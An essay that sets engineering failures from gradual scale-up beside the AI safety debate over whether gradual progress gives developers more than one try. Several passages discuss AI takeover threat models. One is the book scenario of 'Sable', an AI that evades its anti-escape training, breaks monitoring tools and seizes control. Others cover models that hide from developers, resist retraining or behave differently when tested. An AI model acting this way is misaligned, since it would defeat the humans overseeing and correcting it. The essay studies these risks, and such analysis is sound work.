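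Engineers were trying to correct the motion of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge before it collapsed in 1940, but they were too slow, and a fix borrowed from other bridges didn't work on this one. The warning was also misleading, because the deck had moved in vertical waves for months and the bridge had survived. On November 7, in a wind of about 42 miles per hour, the deck began to twist instead. The twisting changed the airflow in a way that made the deck twist harder, so above a certain wind speed the motion gained more energy from the wind than the structure could absorb. The main span fell a little over an hour after the twisting began. The vertical waves were a sign that the deck was too flexible, but they weren't a mild form of the twisting, and someone who had watched them all summer might have concluded that the bridge could withstand the wind.

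*The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff, 1941), the report of the federal inquiry, blamed the collapse on excessive flexibility. Othmar Ammann had designed the Bronx-Whitestone Bridge, which also moved in the wind and later needed stiffening. A few months after the collapse, the engineer J. K. Finch wrote that the Tacoma bridge's motions were not new but "had simply been forgotten." He pointed out that wind had wrecked a number of light suspension bridges in the nineteenth century. John Roebling had designed the Brooklyn Bridge to be stable in wind for that reason.

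### How success uses up a margin

Sibly and Walker noticed that famous bridge disasters had happened about 30 years apart: the Dee in 1847, the Tay in 1879, Quebec in 1907 and Tacoma in 1940. They thought each had followed a similar course. Engineers introduce a new kind of bridge and build the first ones cautiously. When these hold up, later engineers make the design longer, lighter or cheaper. Eventually an effect that hardly mattered in the early bridges, such as wind or twisting, brings one down. By then the people who knew the limits of the original method have often retired.

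The engineer and historian Henry Petroski developed this into a general account of how success leads to failure. A bridge that stands shows that its safety margin was large enough, but not how much of the margin was necessary. Designers under pressure to save money are tempted to treat the rest as waste. Each reduction seems justified because the last bridge stood, and designers learn that they have gone too far only when one collapses. Petroski extended the 30-year pattern and expected another major failure around 2000. That June, London's Millennium footbridge swayed so much under its first crowds that it closed after two days. Nobody was seriously hurt, and engineers fixed the sway with dampers.

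The 30-year interval between major bridge disasters is probably not meaningful, because there have been many disasters and the pattern leaves out some of the worst, such as Ashtabula in 1876 and the Silver Bridge in 1967. The account of why safety margins shrink is more convincing, because the documents from Tacoma show it happening. The same could happen in AI. OpenAI may well be right that it was too cautious with GPT-2, but a company that removes a precaution will have good results for a while whether or not the precaution was necessary.

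### Software that had worked before

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on June 4, 1996. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the inquiry's report, traces the loss to guidance software that had flown without trouble on Ariane 4. The part of this software that aligned the guidance system before launch kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, because on earlier Ariane rockets that made it easier to restart an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

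Ariane 5's guidance software converted a number related to the rocket's sideways speed into a format that could hold nothing above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up sideways speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number became too large and the guidance computer shut down. The backup computer was running the same software and had already shut down for the same reason. The main computer then read an error message as flight data and swung the engines hard to one side.

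The programmers had considered this kind of error and found seven variables that could cause it. They protected four and left the other three alone because they believed, correctly for Ariane 4, that these were physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

Suppose the number had reached a quarter of its limit on Ariane 4, leaving a generous fourfold margin. If the number rose in proportion to sideways speed, a rocket with twice the sideways speed would have used half the range, and one with three times the speed would have used three-quarters. Both would have flown normally, but a rocket just over four times as fast would have lost all guidance. Flying more rockets in between would have given engineers a warning only if someone had recorded the number and compared it with the limit. Engineers who checked only whether the rockets reached orbit would have seen no sign of trouble before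 the failure.

Lions says that either of two ground tests could also have exposed the fault. Engineers could have fed the guidance system simulated signals from an Ariane 5 flight, but the project partners had agreed to leave the new flight path out of the system's requirements. Engineers could also have included the real guidance units in the larger simulations of the whole flight, but those simulations used a substitute, partly because the real units had already qualified on their own.

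Unlike Tacoma and Morton, Ariane 5 had no mild failure for engineers to notice first. The correction argument assumes that a fault will cause small problems before large ones. Some faults do, but a growing value causes no error until it exceeds the limit of its number format.

### Flying a little faster each time

Test pilots face a danger much like the one at Tacoma. Above a certain speed, an aircraft's wing or tail can flutter, meaning that the airflow feeds its vibration until it breaks. Pilots therefore approach an aircraft's top speed in small steps. At each step, the crew shakes the aircraft while engineers measure its damping, or how quickly the vibration dies away. The engineers compare the result with their predictions and decide whether the pilot may go faster.

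In this made-up example, the aircraft behaves perfectly well at every speed the pilot has tried:

| Speed | Damping |
|---|---|
| 300 knots | 4.0% |
| 325 knots | 3.4% |
| 350 knots | 2.6% |
| 375 knots | 1.6% |
| 400 knots (predicted) | 0.4% |
| 425 knots (predicted) | −1.0% |

The aircraft would survive all four tests, so a team that checked only for survival would have no reason to stop before 425 knots, where the vibration would grow instead of dying away. If the team also tracked the damping, they would see it falling faster and faster, and would stop at 375 knots to change the design.

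Raising the speed in small steps works because engineers know from the theory of flutter to measure damping, which falls before anything breaks. They can also read the results before the next step, and the pilot can slow down. The method can still fail, because damping can fall very suddenly near the critical speed. In 1938 a German airliner, the Junkers Ju 90, crashed during flutter tests. American rules for large airliners therefore also require manufacturers to show by analysis that the aircraft won't flutter at speeds up to 15% beyond its design limits.

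Bridge engineers adopted a similar approach after the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed. The Washington State Department of Transportation says engineers now make suspension bridges streamlined, resistant to twisting, or both, and that any bridge built with US federal money must first have a model tested in a wind tunnel. Some bridges built since are far longer than the one that fell.

### The scale-ups nobody investigates

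A list of disasters is a poor guide to how often gradual scale-up fails, because successful scale-ups don't prompt inquiries. The Chemical Safety Board counted 167 serious accidents involving reactive chemicals in the United States between January 1980 and June 2001, but it did not count the processes that companies scaled up safely. If there were 1,000 of those a year, the failure rate would have been under 1% even if every accident had been a failed scale-up, and many weren't. Lions notes that reviews in a programme the size of Ariane 5 successfully deal with "literally thousands" of problems.

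Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Many plants must have had a few batches that ran hot and never exploded. A company that stopped production after every odd reading would produce very little, and its engineers would spend most of their time on harmless faults.

Engineering scale-up failures show that gradual scale-up can go wrong even when people are watching and nothing is trying to fool them, but they can't show that it usually does. How much this matters for AI depends on how much harm a failure could do. An industry can tolerate a 1% failure rate if each failure destroys one plant, but not if a single failure could do irreversible harm to everyone.

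The cases also give the correction argument some support. In every case except perhaps the Dee, investigators could point to a feasible test or analysis that would probably have revealed the danger beforehand. T2 could have heated its mixture a little further in the laboratory, and the Ariane engineers could have simulated the new flight path. Those tests were possible because chemists and engineers already understood a good deal about how such systems fail, whereas AI developers know much less about how AI systems fail.

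### What AI developers could borrow

In 2021, Joshua Achiam, now OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that AI safety would succeed if the field adopted practices common in other engineering professions, and that people worried about extinction were foolish to reject them. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Byrnes (2026) replied that those practices are necessary but that nobody knows how to apply them to AGI. Byrnes worked for about six years as a physicist at an engineering firm that built, among other things, guidance systems for nuclear missiles.

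In Byrnes's account, high-reliability engineers know exactly what a device must do and in what conditions, and their model of how it works firmly predicts that it will succeed. They then run tests that produce large amounts of data, and compare the data with the model to find what they have overlooked. A test that shows only that the device passed is of limited use to them. Flutter testing fits this description well. The Ariane team had much of the same discipline, but left the new flight path out of the conditions it specified.

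Byrnes thinks AGI fails the first requirement. A bridge designer can state how far a bridge may sway in a given wind, but nobody can write down in advance what an AGI should do each day to found and run an innovative company, just as nobody in 1994 could have given Jeff Bezos instructions for running a cloud computing business. Byrnes argues that listing what the AGI must not do wouldn't solve this, because a clever system will find loopholes in any list it follows to the letter, and one that follows the spirit of the rules would need only "Don't do bad things."

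One commenter points out that AI companies already write long specifications for their models, and that these keep growing. Detailed rules can settle cases on which well-meaning people disagree, such as how much medical advice to give. But these specifications describe what developers want. Byrnes says developers lack a model that predicts whether they will get it in conditions they haven't tested, and a specification doesn't provide one.

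Byrnes also argues that it makes no difference whether progress is gradual or sudden. If people fear that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere, it doesn't help to test one with a tenth of the yield, then one with two-tenths, and so on. This is right if all they learn from each test is whether the atmosphere caught fire. The imaginary series of rockets has the same problem. But if physicists also measured how close the air came to burning, and had a theory relating this to yield, they could learn a lot from the small bombs. Gradual progress in AI would be much more useful if developers had something like damping to measure. As Perez and Nanda suggested, they might measure the probability that a model assigns to a harmful action, but this would work only if models don't behave differently when they recognize a test.

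Another commenter is more hopeful because developers will have whole data centres of AIs. If 99.9% of them are aligned, engineers could use existing methods for building reliable systems from unreliable parts. Those methods depend on the parts failing for different reasons. Ariane 5's backup guidance computer was useless because it was identical to the main one, and thousands of copies of one model may also all fail for the same reason.

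MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, by a former ExxonMobil engineer, distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones. A driver soon notices a flat tyre, but may not discover that the spare is flat until it is needed. T2's emergency vent had a hidden failure like this for 174 batches. The engineer is alarmed that AI training can turn evident failures into hidden ones. Oil refinery engineers don't have to worry about this, because a stuck valve doesn't learn to look as if it works.

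The article also compares levels of risk. A well-run refinery routinely accepts at most about a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a given hazard will kill someone. NASA accepts at most a 1 in 270 chance that a single mission will kill its crew. In a 2023 survey, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. The engineer admits that the comparison is rough, because the refinery's figure is based on decades of records about pumps and valves, while the survey's is based on opinion. But the lack of such records for AI is a reason for caution, since a mature industry does not start an operation that it can't show is safe enough.

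*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that software-related accidents in modern aircraft have happened because the safety requirements were wrong, never because the software failed to meet them. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, Boeing had not dealt with the danger that a single faulty sensor could make the software push the nose down. The Ariane 5 rocket's guidance computer likewise shut down after an error, as its specification required.

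Testing alone could not have produced this record. Designers of critical aircraft systems aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, they would need about three billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years, so they rely instead on understanding how the software works. A million copies of an AI model could accumulate three billion hours in about four months, which is an advantage over aircraft. But those hours count only if they are run under conditions like the ones developers are worried about, and the cooling did not fail in any of T2's 133 batches.

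Since nobody understands AI models well enough to follow the aircraft method, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend surrounding them with simpler devices, which they call guards, that people do understand. A guard can shut down a nuclear plant when a few measurements, such as temperature and pressure, leave a safe range, without detailed information about what is happening in the core. A vent set at 75 pounds per square inch would have been a guard for T2, and it would probably have worked even though the owners didn't know about the second reaction.

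In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby complained that AI companies' safety plans did not mention such methods. The companies have since moved some way towards them, for instance by cutting training off from the internet and blocking suspicious actions automatically. A guard is easiest to build when the safe range is simple to define. "No connection to the internet" is a simple limit, although OpenAI still had trouble enforcing it. Limits are harder to define for an AI that runs a company, because it has to send messages, spend money and sign contracts, and a harmful contract may look much like a good one.

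## Whether gradual progress gives more than one attempt

Engineers learned from the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge and built better bridges. Nobody could learn this way from a failure on the first critical try, when a misaligned AI could take control irreversibly. People who argue from gradual progress have to show either that developers would get a second try or that practice on weaker systems would prepare them well enough to succeed on the first.

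### What makes a try critical

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, places the first critical try at the first point when AIs could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. From then on, people can no longer rely on the AIs losing and are safe only if the AIs choose not to try. Developers may not know when they pass this point. Each more powerful system they build later is another critical try.

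Having only one try doesn't make failure likely. Carlsmith gives the example of sipping from a new bottle of water, which nobody worries about even though the sip would be fatal if the water were poisoned. People also sometimes get very hard things right the first time. The moon landing worked because engineers had practised in safer conditions that were similar enough to the real ones. Carlsmith thinks the main worry about AI is that such practice may be impossible, and he treats this as a separate claim that needs its own argument.

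### Learning something and learning enough

Christiano had made a similar distinction two years earlier in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He accepted that developers have to succeed on the first critical try but disagreed that they can learn nothing before it. The distinction matters a great deal because, as Christiano agrees, solving a scientific problem without experiments would be incredibly hard.

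Yudkowsky answered in May 2026 with a long and angry essay, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly every mental task). He says his claim is that people won't learn enough from weaker systems, not that they will learn nothing. His 2022 list, *AGI ruin*, supports him, since it says people can gather "all sorts of information" from systems too weak to kill them. A commenter on the essay compares the misunderstanding to a conversation between two painters. Alice asks whether they will sell enough paintings to cover the rent, and Bob complains that she is downplaying the importance of selling paintings.

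Sam Marks, an alignment researcher whose old comment Yudkowsky's defenders had cited as an example of the mistake, replied that this does not resolve the real disagreement. Marks accepts that there will be critical tries, but thinks the chance of disaster at each one depends heavily on what people do beforehand with weaker AIs, such as studying their faults, getting them to do useful research and strengthening the world's defences. Yudkowsky evidently thinks it depends on this much less. Marks calls the difference quantitative and says the essay gave him no reason to change his estimate.

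### One shot at the real test

The dispute had grown sharper in September 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and that "humanity only gets one shot at the real test." They compare the problem to running nuclear reactors, keeping computers secure and launching space probes, which no mechanic can reach once they have left Earth.

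Yudkowsky's 2026 essay develops the comparison with two NASA missions. The Viking 1 lander could receive new software by radio, so engineers could repair some faults from Earth. In November 1982, after the lander had spent six years on Mars, NASA sent it an update meant to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. This cut the radio link that engineers needed to repair the mistake, and NASA never regained contact.

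AI developers also hope to make repairs after launch. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes that even if researchers can't solve alignment, they can catch a misaligned model and fix it. This would work for most faults. But a fault that made the model hide from its developers or resist retraining would prevent its own repair, like the lost antenna.

The Mars Observer, which cost $813 million, failed for a subtler reason. It fell silent in August 1993 after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators think fuel and oxidizer probably leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes during the weightless flight, and exploded as the engine prepared to restart. NASA had experience from earlier probes, could test equipment in vacuum chambers and knew the relevant physics extremely well, but it couldn't reproduce the whole flight on the ground.

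These two cases show that even extensive, good preparation can fail, but they were chosen as failures, so they don't show how often that happens. Many probes have reached Mars. NASA got a second chance, and its next Mars orbiter arrived safely in 1997. Yudkowsky thinks people won't get a second chance with superintelligence. One reader of the essay points out that a single try can still have good odds. Germany had only one try at invading France in 1940, and it succeeded.

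### Collier's reply and Harms's answer

Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, argues that the book's case depends on a sudden leap that the authors hardly defend. She notes that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, yet it has spent years there. If progress is continuous, even fairly fast, she writes, "it follows that we'll have more than one shot at the goal." She thinks the claim that people get only one shot assumes that today's systems are too different from a superintelligence for anyone to learn about it by studying them.

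Harms (2025), in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, replied that people can have relevant experience and still get only one shot. Harms, who works at MIRI, imagined astronomers discovering an asteroid too late for more than one attempt to deflect it. People in this scenario already have spacecraft and know a lot about flying them, but they still get only one attempt because failure would be global, lethal and irreversible.

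Harms then gives the strongest version of Collier's argument he can. Players of a role-playing game fight weak monsters to prepare for the strongest one, and developers could likewise fail repeatedly with weak AIs until they were skilled enough to align a dangerous one. Harms thinks there is some truth in this and would like the practice period to be long and slow. But he describes it as a chance to learn from failures at related and probably easier goals. If a weak AI tries to take over and loses, people may learn something useful, but they still have no experience with an AI that could win.

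Harms is right on the narrow point that continuous progress doesn't by itself give developers a second attempt at surviving a system that can take over. Yudkowsky uses the example of a startup. A shoe company can redesign its shoe many times, but its founders usually get one try at making the company succeed before the money runs out. AI developers may likewise get several chances to correct each fault in their models and still have only one chance at the whole project.

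In the comments, Collier made a more modest claim than in her review. She said she had meant that there is a fairly strong argument that gradual progress might save everyone, not that it certainly would. She thought the book needed to refute this argument to justify its title, and she would have agreed with a book that called the chance of extinction unacceptably high. Harms agreed that the book doesn't prove extinction is certain. By the end, they disagreed about how likely practice is to be enough and how easily a superintelligence could take over.

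Yudkowsky also argues that continuous progress can be too fast to allow corrections, and he uses the German invasion of France in 1940 as an example. French commanders expected the Ardennes forest to delay a German army for at least three days, and probably a week, but the Germans got through faster. The invasion was continuous, with one battalion crossing after another, but France couldn't rebuild its fortifications between the first battalion's arrival and the next. As a commenter notes, the example works because forts take far longer to build than an army takes to cross a forest. AI developers would be in the same position only if repairs took much longer than the dangerous stretch of progress. The slow repairs of 2026 make this a serious possibility, but slower progress would avoid it.

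Christiano may now expect less time than he once did. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* gives a second-hand report of a recent conversation in which Christiano put the chance of a slow takeoff at only 40%. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. A faster takeoff could still be continuous, but it would leave developers fewer months for practice.

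### Sable

The book contains a story that both sides use as a test case. A company called Galvanic trains an AI named Sable, using a new technique that lets it apply far more computing power to a problem at once. Sable reasons in an internal code that people can't read directly. Galvanic's engineers leave it thinking for 16 hours overnight. It realizes that it could change its own weights to gain skills, and it finds a way around its training against escaping. Its thinking also drifts into concepts so unlike the old ones that the tools used to monitor it stop working. Sable eventually takes control of the world, and it becomes vastly more intelligent only afterwards.

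Harms says the authors left an intelligence explosion out of their takeover story to show that their argument doesn't need one. Collier thinks the story still depicts a radical break, because an AI gains the ability and the desire to escape in a single night, and no earlier model in the story could improve itself during training.

One commenter, whose name the page doesn't preserve, would be easy to mistake for a defender of sudden leaps but argues the opposite.

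On this reading, Sable's predecessors had already thought about avoiding retraining and had fallen into traps set to catch escape attempts. Sable differs mainly in that its plan works. Its new power comes from three technical advances that arrive together, and the commenter thinks the change from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about as large. GPT-5 had tools such as web search, had learned to reason by solving problems that a computer could score, and had trained on text written by other models. The commenter admits to treating several releases as one, which makes the change look larger than any single step users saw.

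Another commenter partly agrees with Collier, since the story does include a sudden gain in ability that breaks the oversight tools. But the tools could also break without any gain. Suppose a humourless overseer reads an AI's thoughts, and the AI starts to use sarcasm. The words look the same as before, but the overseer no longer understands what they mean.

The two readings conflict less than the argument implies. Because Galvanic combined several ordinary advances in one training run, Sable can fit the trend in AI progress and still be a jump for the people who have to control it. Galvanic could have added one advance at a time and tested a model after each. An intermediate Sable might then have made a clumsier escape attempt, and the engineers might have caught it.

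Collier then asks why lessons from current models would not help to contain Sable, if its behaviour is only a stronger form of what people have already seen in them. The book's answer is that companies restrain their models with "clever tricks" that fail once an AI's abilities are deep enough. Collier objects that calling the restraints shallow and the abilities deep assumes the conclusion. Her respondents partly answer this by pointing out that any continuous story of a takeover must include a first plan that succeeds. This is true, but it applies only if the AI's abilities eventually exceed whatever is holding it back.

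### Power depends on the defences too

Collier argues that no level of intelligence is enough to take over the world, because the outcome also depends on what everyone else can do and how they respond. She doubts, for example, that an AI could design a biological weapon purely by thinking, since the biologists she consulted expected the work to require many slow experiments. She also credits Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organization Redwood Research, with pointing out that the world that first builds a superintelligence will already have had other powerful AIs for some time, and may be much better prepared than today's.

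Suppose an AI can take over once its ability exceeds the strength of the world's defences. Ability starts at 50 and grows by 10% with each generation of models, while defences start at 100.

| Growth in defences per generation | First generation able to take over |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8th |
| 5% | 15th |
| 8% | 38th |
| 10% | None |

The critical try never comes if defences keep pace, but it comes eventually if they fall even slightly behind, however smooth the progress. In the second row, the 15th generation is the first that could win, although it is only 10% more capable than the 14th. The developers would have practised only on the 14 earlier generations, all of which would have lost.

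The difficulty is that strong defences would probably depend on AI. A company might need one superintelligent system to stop another from breaking into its network, and then everyone's safety would depend on the defenders as well. Carlsmith therefore distinguishes four ways in which AIs could be in a position to take control:

| Who could take control | How people might prevent it |
|---|---|
| One AI by itself | Keep the rest of the world strong relative to every single AI |
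| Several AIs working together | Rely less on AIs to restrain AIs, and keep them from coordinating |
| Many AIs acting separately at about the same time | Harder, because cutting off their communication isn't enough |
| Many AIs acting separately over a long period | Notice and reverse each attempt before the next |

Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI can ever take over. He expects the middle two cases to be hard to avoid forever if AI development continues. AIs could act at the same time without agreeing to, for instance because a war had weakened everyone or because the others saw one of them start.

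A commenter on *Contra Collier on IABIED* expects no critical try at all. The commenter compares AI to genetically enhanced people, who might gradually come to run companies and governments without any moment at which someone built "the superhuman". On this view, AIs will gradually take on more responsibility while developers correct each release. But there could still be a time after which the AIs would win if enough of them turned on people, whether or not anyone noticed it pass. Failure at that point would require many systems to go wrong together, which makes it less likely if their faults are independent. This requirement offers much less protection if most of the systems are copies of the same model.

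### How anyone could be sure

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks Yudkowsky and Soares skip the most important period, between AI of roughly human ability and strong superintelligence. In remarks that another commenter on Harms's essay quotes, he describes people aligning an AI slightly weaker than themselves, then working with that AI to align the next one, and so on. He thinks getting from AI that automates AI research to superintelligence could take months or years, and sees no good argument for a sudden leap. In a later exchange he asked how anyone could be so confident that all the work done in this period, including work by AIs, would not be enough.

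Suppose, for illustration, that a carelessly built superintelligence would have 100 faults, each with an independent 5% chance of causing an irreversible disaster. Developers can remove the faults that also appear in weaker systems.

| Faults removed through practice | Faults left | Chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.6% |
| 50 | 50 | 8% |
| 80 | 20 | 36% |
| 90 | 10 | 60% |
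| 99 | 1 | 95% |

If practice removes half of the faults, survival becomes about 13 times as likely, but the chance of disaster is still above 90%. Christiano could fairly say that developers had learned a lot, and Yudkowsky could fairly reply that it was not enough.

To be 95% sure of disaster, someone would have to know that at least 59 faults would remain. Nobody has a way to count them, so MacAskill's question is a good one. But someone who wanted to keep the risk below 1% would have to know that none remained, which is even harder. Uncertainty about the number therefore weakens both the book's case for being confident and the case for going ahead because practice will probably suffice.

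Gradual progress may also create more critical tries. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes this argument in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. He expects each generation of AI to help build the next, so each handover could lead to disaster. He thinks people would have about a two-in-three chance of getting through one such try if there were no other problems, such as competitive pressure. At those odds, the chance of at least one disaster is 56% over two independent tries and 87% over five.

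Later tries might be safer, because the AIs that passed the earlier ones could help. If the risk started at one-third and halved each time, the chance of surviving every try would never fall below about 47%, however many there were. Kokotajlo expects the series to end when AIs find an alignment method that works for all their successors. MacAskill's chain is reassuring only if the risk falls quickly enough from each link to the next.

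### What weaker systems would have to show

Yudkowsky had argued that even if AI improves gradually, the problems change in a crucial way once AIs are able to take over. According to Shlegeris, the two sides would need to settle whether the failures that matter would have appeared in weaker models if people had looked harder. Yudkowsky's position requires that some important failures would not have appeared even then.

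Whether developers get more than one attempt may depend on when the first sharp left turn happens. In *It matters when the first sharp left turn happens*, Jermyn worries about a first turn near human-level ability, partly because researchers would not yet have powerful AI tools to help them study it. If a turn happened in a weaker system, researchers could see which corrections survived it. Surviving such a turn would be far better evidence that a correction is robust than surviving an ordinary upgrade. Nobody has observed a complete turn of the kind Soares describes.

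Developers could also test their understanding of future failures by predicting, before they train each new model, which failures will occur and which corrections will hold. If each generation produced fewer failures of a kind nobody had predicted, they would have more reason to trust their next forecast. The Good–Turing estimate is a rough statistical method for estimating how much remains unseen. If developers had recorded 200 failures, and 10 of them were of kinds seen only once, the chance that the next failure would be of a new kind would be about 10 in 200, or 5%.

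That estimate holds only if the next failure comes from the same conditions as the others, and Yudkowsky denies that it will. He points out that lending someone ten dollars can't show whether they would steal a billion, because a sensible thief would return the ten. An AI that expects to lose has a similar reason to behave, even if it has never thought about deceiving anyone.

Useful evidence would therefore have to show that a model's behaviour doesn't depend on its chance of winning. Researchers could give models a series of apparently better opportunities, with more money, less oversight or wider access, and measure whether misconduct becomes more common. If it didn't, that would be encouraging, provided the models believed the opportunities were real. Tools for reading a model's internal workings could help check whether they did. Much of Kokotajlo's remaining hope rests on these tools,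 because they might reveal a dangerous plan while people could still stop it. Another commenter replied that a company might see the warning and continue anyway because it feared a competitor.

Kokotajlo suggests two ways to make a critical try less dangerous. Developers can make it less of a first try by testing very similar systems in very similar situations. They can make it less critical by adding monitoring and backup defences, or by rewarding AIs for cooperating, so that a single failure is survivable. Both would help, but gradual progress can't remove one limit on the tests. Developers can vary the AI's money, oversight and access separately and see whether good behaviour holds each time, but they can't make all these changes together at full strength without giving the AI a real opportunity to take control.
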